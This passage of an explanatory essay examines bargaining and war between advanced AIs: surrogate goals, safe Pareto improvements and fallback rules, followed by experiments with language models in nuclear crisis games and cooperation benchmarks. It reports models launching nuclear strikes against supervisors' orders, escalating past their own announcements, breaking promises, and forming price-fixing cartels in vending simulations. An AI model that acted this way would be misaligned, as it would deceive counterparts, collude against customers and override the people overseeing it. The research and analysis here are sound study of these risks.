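| 100% | 0.40 | Yes | 0.15 |

At 40 percent, A's threats are too weak to be worth making. At 60 percent they usually work, but A carries them out in 18 percent of cases (0.3 × 0.6), and the two sides lose a combined 0.5 each time. The numbers are invented, but Clifton and colleagues say that some of the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal modelling supports the general point. Better inspection can also backfire. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* cites a 2023 result by Kovarik and colleagues that being able to simulate another agent can leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

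This weakens the case for giving AIs better commitment tools of every kind and trusting that peace will follow. DiGiovanni instead wants to speed up cooperative commitments specifically.

### Threats against the living world

Two AIs have little reason to destroy crops or poison rivers on purpose if neither cares about humans, but if one does, the other has more reason to cause such damage.

Suppose B values a region's farmland and the people who live on it at 0.3 of the prize. A doesn't value them at all and could destroy them while losing 0.02 itself. A can threaten the region and demand almost 0.3 from B. If B had been indifferent too, the threat would have gained A nothing, so B's concern for the people gives A a reason to target them.

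An AI that obeys a government is in much the same position, because the government cares about its own population. Kokotajlo argues that if an AI with good values got into fights with other value systems, people would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

B could commit never to give in to such threats, but this protects the hostages only if potential attackers expect it. If A knows about B's commitment before deciding whether to threaten B, a threat is pointless. If A instead bound itself earlier, because it expected B to give in, it has to destroy the region when B refuses.

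### Surrogate goals

One proposed remedy is for an AI to adopt a surrogate goal, an additional goal that nobody had before, so that an attacker's threats against it work as well as threats against what the AI really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea comes from unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

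B could build a successor that hates something harmless, such as A simulating clouds (an example from Clifton and colleagues), slightly more than it hates the destruction of farmland. If the successor is equally likely to give in to either threat, and simulating clouds takes fewer resources, A will threaten to simulate clouds instead of destroying farmland. If the successor then refuses one demand in five, each refusal leads A to run a pointless weather simulation on some of its computers rather than ruin farmland.

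B still gives in as often as before, so surrogate goals don't stop extortion. They only make failed extortion less destructive. A can't be completely sure that B's dislike of clouds is real, so it takes a risk by switching. The new goal therefore has to be slightly stronger than the old one.

DiGiovanni thinks B may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. If B instead decides how hard to bargain knowing that only clouds are at stake, it may refuse far more demands, which would give A good reason to threaten the farmland again.

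Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. To prevent misalignment, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that if a war killed the humans, the surviving AI could no longer get that approval, and suggests an exception for surrogate goals in that case. The exception would come too late to save the people killed, and developers may be reluctant to let an AI change its own goals unsupervised.

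A surrogate goal deflects only damage that an AI does in order to carry out a threat. It wouldn't prevent soot from an attack on a rival's factories, or heat from a wartime building boom.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off and at least one sometimes better off, whatever they would otherwise have done. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea for people who send representatives to play a game for them. The people can jointly tell their representatives to ignore some strategies, or to value outcomes differently from how the people themselves do. They look for instructions that help everyone without having to predict how the representatives will play.

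This matters because two AIs on the edge of war may each expect the other to back down, so that both see a fair compromise as a loss. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how they could still agree on something. In one version of Chicken, for example, B can also concede everything, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this unprompted, because it always does better by swerving.

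The two sides agree to write "Dare" or "Swerve" on paper, reveal their choices together, and let the result determine what they really do:

| Choices (A, B) | Payoffs in real Chicken | Payoffs when they play on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "Dare" and B writes "Swerve", B concedes everything and A gives B 3, so A ends with 5 and B with 3. If both write "Dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. Each then gets −2 on average instead of −9.

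Each payoff on paper is half the real one plus 2.5, so the temptations and risks keep the same proportions. A side that would have dared in the real game has the same reasons to write "Dare". The two sides don't have to agree on who would have won, because in every row the payoffs on paper are at least as good for both as the real ones.

The method needs some unused value to share, and here the option to concede provides it. Without that option, every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, and payments between the two sides can't raise that total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider. A and B agree never to crash, but if both write "Dare" they pay the outsider 24, so each still ends up with −9. If the outsider thinks this has a 1 in 36 chance of happening, A and B can sell it the right to the payment for up to 2/3 and share the proceeds whatever they write.

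This arrangement is very good for anyone living nearby, because the AIs suffer the losses of a war without fighting one. But the outsider must have no influence over how A and B play, even though it would profit if they both dared. If there are perhaps ten powerful minds in the world, a disinterested outsider rich enough to take part may be hard to find.

Finding a safe improvement can also be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that under some assumptions the search is NP-complete, which means it has no known fast general method. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found efficient methods for their versions of the problem. In tests on 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes, allowing payments made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make agreement harder, because the two sides could haggle over who gets the gain. If two AIs each insist on a different improvement, they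 may get neither.

### Fallback rules

AIs might find it easier to agree on what to do if their demands clash than to agree on the prize. Clifton and colleagues suggest layers of commitments, in which AIs whose first demands are incompatible try a second bargaining procedure, and then a third. At the last layer, they could simulate the war and accept the result instead of fighting.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a half share. B demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Under a fallback rule, both keep their demands, but each proposes that if the demands clash, they fight for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they still go to war, but without the weapon that would have ruined everything for both of them.

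DiGiovanni and colleagues worked out when AIs that can read each other's programs would choose such a rule. If their demands clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both sides. Otherwise the clash goes ahead. Under certain assumptions about the AIs' beliefs, neither AI has to end up with less than it would get from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In the 0.7 example, that means each gets at least 0.3, the amount it would get by giving in completely.

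This sounds safe for A to offer, because B gets no more from a clash than from surrendering. But the fear of war was also what kept B from binding itself. Suppose the AIs improve the outcome of a clash and then adjust how often they bind themselves:

| What each gets after a clash | How often each AI binds itself | How often they clash | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (war) | 50% | 25% | 0.40 |
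| 0.2 | 67% | 44% | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | Always | Always | 0.30 |

If the AIs had still bound themselves only half the time, a fallback worth 0.3 would have raised their average from 0.40 to 0.45. But the fallback removes the penalty for a greedy demand, and both AIs end up worse off. Humans might still prefer the bottom row if the fallback was a simulated war, but they would not prefer the middle row if it was a smaller real war that happened almost twice as often.

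In 2026 DiGiovanni acknowledged a flaw of this kind in the 2024 method, which invites exploitation by offering the fallback unconditionally. The likely repair is for A to offer it only if B's demand is no higher than it would have been without the offer. To check this, A has to know what B would have demanded in that case, which is harder than learning what B will do. The proofs also assume that neither AI expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

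DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements without special help, but worries that an early AI, or the people directing it, will make a crude commitment that rules these improvements out.

### The dangerous early period

Clifton and colleagues worry that AIs will be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can prevent them. In that interval, AIs may be little better than humans at proving their strength or keeping promises. Nuclear weapons already exist, and an AI could help start a nuclear war without deeply understanding other minds. Building a trustworthy joint successor or reading a rival's intentions may be much harder.

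An AI that could make itself readable might still decide not to. Suppose A is one month ahead of B, and a redesign that would let B inspect A takes three months. If B keeps working at full speed, A ends up two months behind. Both would be safer if they redesigned themselves together, but neither could inspect the other until the redesigns were done, so each would have to trust the other to stop racing in the meantime.

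The pressure against making this sacrifice is greatest in a close race. A large lead makes the sacrifice easier, since an AI a year ahead could spend three months on a redesign and still be in front, but the leader also has less need for an agreement.

Time may not remove every obstacle. Clifton and colleagues suggest that a rival may only be able to learn how willing a very complex AI civilisation is to fight by running simulations of it that take a lot of computing power. Even then, the rival may be unable to confirm that it has simulated the right thing.

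### Obedient AIs

During this early period, governments and companies may still direct the most powerful AIs, and an AI that faithfully follows their instructions can still start a war they don't want. If two rival leaders each tell their AI to accept no less than 60 percent of whatever is in dispute, a clash becomes more certain the more reliably the AIs obey. Requiring the AIs to consult their overseers before each commitment would help, but it takes time, and a government that fears its rival will commit first may remove that step.

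An AI could also learn to bargain badly from the people it serves. Human negotiators often assume that any gain for the other side is a loss for them, even when both could gain. Clifton and colleagues warn that an AI might mistake this error for spite and then act spitefully on its owners' behalf. They propose a manual for human overseers that explains which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI. The manual would only need to keep early AIs from locking in something catastrophic before they understand bargaining better, not solve bargaining theory.

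Governments also have to convince each other. In February 2026, Patell and Guest set out ways for the United States to reassure rivals that fear its lead in AI. They divide the measures into signals that would require the country to sacrifice something and guarantees that would make an attack extremely difficult or impossible.

A public promise is a signal of the first type, since breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But suppose an aggressive government values domination at 100 and its reputation at 5. It would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it. A peaceful government would make the same promise, so rivals would learn little from it. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited.

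Near-term options include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how models behave, and hardware mechanisms that keep AIs from having certain capabilities. Other options are changes to personnel, the rules for using AI inside government, and war powers. Escrow arrangements, active shields and automatic degradation are more speculative, partly because they depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. Measures that remove a capability look more promising than pledges about how to use it, provided that rivals can check those measures.

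Such measures may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs reassurance only until then. The United States set a precedent at some points in the Cold War, when it arranged its nuclear forces to favour stability over the ability to win a nuclear war. But governments may not distinguish between a country and its companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. A company's AI could therefore alarm a rival government even if Washington did not control it.

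The United States and China have agreed to much less so far. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

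The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. Such a rule could interrupt the automatic chain of counterattacks in Critch and Tsimerman's story if both countries followed it, but a spoken agreement gives neither side anything to inspect. The incident channel may be more useful in a crisis, because one government could tell the other that an AI had acted without orders. The other would still have to believe it, and a government that had ordered the attack would have a strong reason to send the same message.

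## What do experiments with today's AI systems show?

Advanced AIs don't exist yet, so researchers have instead had today's language models play national leaders, traders and shopkeepers. The models escalated in almost every match when the rules rewarded escalation, but mostly cooperated when the rules enforced their contracts. These results are better evidence of how models respond to incentives than of whether advanced AIs would keep the peace.

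### Nuclear crisis games

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations that could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear strikes. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Some of those models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

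*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a longer and more detailed crisis game. In each game, the players led two nuclear-armed countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

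On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could react until the next turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Each action had a score between −95 and 1,000, with the first tactical nuclear strike at 450, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions. The side with the higher score gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game.

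Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a side chose an action at the nuclear end of the scale, even a warning, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only that side knew the change was accidental. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the game reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, which target cities, but actual strategic attacks were rare. The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

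| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Strategic nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column counts every action that scored 450 or more. Two of those actions are threats against cities, so the 95 percent may include a few games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. In the last column, Gemini chose its one strategic attack deliberately, but GPT-5.2's two were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into all-out attacks. A LessWrong post criticising the accident rule takes its ironic title, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, from this result. The two-to-one ratio mostly reflects the odds that Payne chose for accidents, so it can't be used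 to estimate how often real systems would fail.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model used any of them in the tournament, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 percent of choices. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them.

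### Deadlines and reputations

Nine of the games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two kinds of game. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, while Gemini began dismissing its warnings as bluffs, and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20.

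Payne suspects that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but only up to a point, and that certain defeat pushed it past that point. This fits the earlier argument about final rounds, because a deadline makes it clear in advance which round will be the last.

But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the models were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In another, they were told that their government faced annihilation and that they had to consider all options. In a third, whichever side held more territory on turn 15 would get an entire mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these stakes as much as to the deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two.

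The scenarios about rising and declining powers have a similar weakness. In all of those games, models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, which is the reasoning behind Powell's preventive wars. But the instructions had told the declining side that looking weak would speed up its decline, and Claude cited the scenario's warning that the opportunity might not come again. The models could follow the logic of preventive war, but it is less clear whether they would have arrived at it without these hints.

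Payne's most surprising claim is that trust in each other's word sped up conflict. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. That is a single game, though, and the other two games between copies don't fit the pattern well:

| Players | How credible each found the other | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
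| Claude and Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini and Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other just as much, and they never went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The copies of Gemini trusted each other least and made their first nuclear move soonest. A better reading is that credibility makes each side surer of what the other will do, which helps only if the other shows restraint. This fits Clifton and colleagues' warning that more believable threats can lead to more fighting, but three games are very weak support for this reading.

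Unconditional restraint can backfire. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 reliably said it would hold back and then did, so its opponents escalated at little risk. Every clever rival exploits the program that always scraps its weapon, and GPT-5.2 fared much like that program.

Claude profited from the opposite approach. When little was at stake, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the scale, where the nuclear options begin, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Its opponents could see its recent record and still didn't adjust. In this game, "credibility" meant only a history of keeping one's word, and a player could break its word at any moment, whereas Kalai and colleagues had in mind commitments that a player can't break.

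### What the rules rewarded

*AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at RAND asked whether the design of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The scoring suggests that it did. Only territory counted toward winning, and one side's gain was the other's loss. Fighting wore down both armies, but neither side lost points for dead civilians or ruined farmland. Threats against cities also earned their full territorial value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides another reason to use one.

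Payne's scoring therefore made the damage from war close to zero, which made the bargaining range close to zero too. The models also couldn't sign a settlement dividing the territory, make contracts or inspect each other. So the game provides little evidence about whether AIs would fight a war that would leave both worse off, which the optimists deny. The one outcome that was clearly bad for both was a simultaneous all-out attack, which ended the game in mutual destruction. Every game had a winner, so this never happened.

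The rules don't fully explain the escalation. The same alliance crisis led Claude and Gemini to nuclear threats within 16 turns but produced 40 quiet turns between two copies of GPT-5.2, so models differ in how readily they escalate. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. A commentary in War on the Rocks described the paper as more careful than most of the headlines about it.

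### Single decisions instead of long crises

Models seem to choose the nuclear option much less often when they answer one question at a time. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across all topics.

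The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 to 23 percent of their answers about escalation. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, from another Chinese developer, had the highest. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 percent is a matter of counting. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and with two players choosing each time, a typical game had about 31 chances for somebody to use a nuclear weapon. If each choice independently carried a 2 percent chance, nuclear weapons would appear in

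1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47 percent

of games. A tendency that looks negligible in a single answer can become a serious danger over a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and from the way each escalation invited another, though the two studies also used different models and different lists of actions.

The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 percent of the time, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On about a quarter of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency arises because language models pick their words partly at random. Gemini was the most consistent, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

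This makes it harder for rivals to reassure each other by testing each other's AIs. Suppose an AI threatens nuclear war in one run out of five and isn't trying to hide it. An inspector who tests it once has an 80 percent chance of seeing no threat, and one who tests it ten times still has about an 11 percent chance.

The country the models advised affected their choices more than pressure did. They chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option added at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of the differences between countries may be strategically appropriate, because states have different nuclear doctrines. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy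 of not using nuclear weapons first.

The same follow-up gives the optimists some unexpected support. In the main test, GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control about 70 percent of the time, but the only choices were to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a few of these questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on conditions. So a model that would cooperate on conditions can look hostile in a test that offers only unconditional cooperation.

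None of these numbers has a human baseline. Jensen and colleagues didn't put their scenarios to experts, partly because experts disagree so much. In an earlier wargame between the United States and China, without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Models may therefore be worse than people at managing a crisis, but neither Payne's 95 percent nor the benchmark's 23 percent is enough to establish that.

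### Cooperation when contracts hold

The theory of conditional commitments predicts that selfish players will cooperate once they can bind themselves. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this with six models, four games and more than 50,000 decisions. They told each model to earn as many points as it could for itself. One of the games was a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

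| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the models played each game only once and had no way to make an agreement, the newer ones nearly always defected. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. In the fourth, where several players decide whether to contribute to a common pot, it cooperated about a fifth of the time.

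Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules. In one version, the models could sign a contract that moved points between them depending on what they did. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, so even a selfish player does better by cooperating.

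In another version, the models could let a mediator decide for them, and everyone could read the mediator's plan. A good plan has the mediator cooperate for both players if both let it decide, and defect for a player who is the only one to do so. This works like the programs that read each other's code, except that the experiment supplies a trustworthy mediator.

The models had to design the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on which proposal to use. The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is what the players would earn if everyone defected and 1 is what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

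| Rules | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game, no agreement | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, whose record is visible | 0.32 | Not measured |
| The same, with the records of earlier partners too | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The figures are payoffs, so 0.80 doesn't mean the models cooperated 80 percent of the time. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which people gradually switch to the models that earn more. With repeated play, mediators or contracts, 90 to 100 percent of outcomes ended up cooperative.

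These are the best results for the optimists in any of the experiments. But the same models betrayed each other once the contracts were gone, so they weren't cooperating out of kindness. They mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs and what a rational opponent would do. Newer models were also better at using the new rules. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model without an agreement, earned only 0.24 with a mediator, while both versions of Gemini 3 Flash earned more than 0.85. If that pattern continues, more capable AIs will be better at benefiting from cooperation when agreements are enforced, but less generous without enforcement.

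The last column also bears on Dai's argument that selection will favour minds that coordinate well. In the simulation, selection increased cooperation when the rules enforced agreements and reduced it when they didn't. Cooperative models such as GPT-4o died out in the one-off games. So whether selection produces AIs that cooperate depends on whether agreements can already be enforced.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fullest version of the records could each sustain complete cooperation among rational players. Payoffs in the experiments ranged from 0.23 to 0.80, which illustrates that a peaceful equilibrium can exist without the players reaching it.

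Records of past behaviour helped least, and longer records helped less than short ones. When partners changed, the models were less likely to cooperate with a player who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history. These models made poor use of the memories they had, although Millidge listed long memories among the reasons to expect AIs to cooperate well.

The main limitation is that enforcement was automatic. The program running the experiment moved the points, and no player could refuse to give up points, hide its winnings or attack the mediator. Two powers strong enough to ruin the Earth would have to set up enforcement themselves, and *CoopEval* shows only what might happen after they had done so.

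### When one side doesn't need the other

The games in *CoopEval* are fairly balanced, but two AIs may not depend on each other equally. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies unequal dependence with a board game called CT-Bench. Two players cross a small grid of red and blue squares, and each must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a square. One player's chips are almost all red and the other's are almost all blue. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each leftover chip, and a player who doesn't reach it gets nothing.

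Both players can get home without the other's help on 20 of the 80 boards, neither can on another 20, and only the red player can on the remaining 40. Six models played against copies of themselves, making promises to pay for some of each other's moves. Nothing forced them to keep these promises, and on average they broke about a third. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent, while Qwen-3-30B, a small model from Alibaba, broke 94 percent.

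The models did worst on the unequal boards. Without contracts, no model found an outcome on any of these boards that left both players better off than if they had never interacted. Such outcomes can exist. The red player can earn 70 points alone and the blue player none, but together they can earn 140. If red pays for one of blue's moves, blue pays for two of red's, and both still take a shortest route, red finishes with 75 and blue with 65. To find such a deal, the models have to notice that red could take a different path across blue squares that would make no sense without blue's help.

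Wyse and colleagues then let the models negotiate a binding contract before the game. In the most successful version, a computer program carried out the promised payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract. On the unequal boards, the contract raised the weaker player's score by 68 percent but didn't significantly change the stronger player's.

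This is good news for the weaker player only if the stronger one keeps signing such contracts. These models accepted a contract 86 percent of the time, and on the unequal boards they often agreed to pay for equal numbers of squares, although the red player could have demanded more. A shrewder AI would either bargain harder or refuse. There were signs of harder bargaining when the contracts dealt in points instead of squares. In 39 percent of those contracts on unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. (Humans facing much more capable AIs would be in the blue player's position.)

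The form of the contract also mattered. When the models left their contract in ordinary language and another model judged what it covered, both players reached the goal on only 46 percent of the boards where each needed the other, which is worse than with no contract. The models promised about as many squares as in the programmed version, but then made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they treated those trades as already covered. Advanced AIs would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but an agreement can still do harm by giving both sides the impression that they have settled everything.

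CT-Bench is a small test. Five of the six models played each board only once under each set of rules, and none of them was among the strongest available in 2026. Each model also played only with copies of itself, and AIs from rival companies or countries would be less familiar to each other.

### A cartel of vending machines

Models also make agreements when nobody offers them a contract, sometimes at outsiders' expense. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has models run simulated vending machines for a year and pushes them to make as much money as possible. In one version, the models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this version, Futurism reported. Its rivals were an older Claude model, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., it told one of them that it was already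 coordinating with another, and the unofficial site Claude World reports that it recruited all three.

Newer models have also formed cartels, some more often than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did. But the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of its other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices.

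Nothing enforced these agreements, and a test from the summer of 2026 shows how quickly they can collapse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that three competing models, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, charge at least $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to Reece's (2026) retelling of a TechCrunch account.

Each seller has an incentive to break the agreement. Suppose 300 customers always buy the cheapest drink and split evenly when prices are equal. If all three sellers keep the agreement, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents per bottle and earns $65. Until the others respond, a seller that undercuts them by a cent sells all 300 bottles at a profit of 64 cents per bottle and earns $192.

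Claude Opus 5 broke price agreements 11 times, Sol twice, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, once, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 finished with the most money, an average of $11,182, but one contest isn't enough to show that it won by breaking agreements.

Nobody had told these models to fix prices. They had a goal, rivals and a way to send messages. The customers had no part in the conversation, and they benefited when the models broke their promises to each other. An enforcement system good enough to stop AIs from breaking a peace treaty could also stop them from breaking a price-fixing agreement. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar warning about their own work, that cooperation among AIs can be collusion against everyone else.

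### Playing a role and having something to lose

Role-play experiments cannot test the second premise of the optimistic argument, that AIs would themselves be worse off after a war. A language model playing the leader of a country loses nothing when that country's cities are destroyed in the game, because its chips keep running. An advanced AI in a real war, though, could lose its power supply, its factories and any chance of achieving its goals.

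It is unclear how real stakes would change an AI's behaviour. TechSpot's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* quotes a researcher named Zhao, who suggests that models may not understand stakes as humans do. That would undermine deterrence, which relies on leaders fearing destruction. An AI with chip plants to protect might be much more careful than Gemini was with an imaginary country. But it would also have more to gain by deceiving its rivals, and its goals might make a gamble worth the risk.

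In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the models' goals. Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise points, and Payne gave them a country, a rival and a personality. One of the two leaders was "unpredictable, cunning, dramatic", and models playing that leader described their unpredictable reputation as an asset. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is a fair answer about the differences between models, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without an assigned goal or role.

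The wording of a choice can affect what a model does as much as the choice itself. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, describes a game for nine models in which only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them is always the winning move. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine agreed to play when the same choice was a move in an academic board game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models in Touchent's study recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An AI fighting for its own survival would presumably not change its decision because of the language of the question.

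*CoopEval* shows that current models can recognise a profitable deal and sign it, and CT-Bench shows that they often miss one when it requires planning a new route. These findings are evidence about whether AIs could find better deals than war, but not about whether they would want those deals or could enforce them against an armed rival.

A more informative experiment would combine the two kinds of game. It would start with a crisis like Payne's, but take points from both sides for destruction and let them divide the territory by agreement. Researchers could then add contracts, inspection and a rival that grows stronger every turn, one at a time, to see how each affected whether the models fought or settled. The models would still be playing roles, but both sides would have a reason to avoid war.

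The gap between role-play and reality is much smaller for AIs that work for governments. A language model used as a military adviser really would be playing a role written by someone else, with goals from its instructions and no stake of its own. The unstable answers and sensitivity to wording are direct warnings about such advisers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* imagines two countries that sign an arms control agreement and then each rely on their own AI for help with decisions. Inspectors can count warheads, but there is no method yet for verifying that an AI won't recommend a catastrophic escalation.

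## How does peace change the price of keeping the Earth livable?

A ceasefire alone would not remove the danger from unlimited industrial growth. The AIs would also have to limit that growth, which would require far less sacrifice if they all did it together.

### How peaceful industry could ruin the planet

The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space as infrared light. If industry adds heat, the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat away. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes computers' waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of the computation.

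Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from a simple balance of incoming and outgoing energy. With their values for the Earth, it comes to

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1].

Here Q is the industrial heat in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface (about 0.04 today), 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvin, and 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, also in watts per square metre. The table applies the formula to three levels of warming that Balbi and Lingam discuss.

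| Warming | Possible result | Q | Doublings of today's energy use | Time at 1% growth a year | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6°C | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 20 | 9 | 630 years | 9 years |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans | 42 | 10 | 700 years | 10 years |
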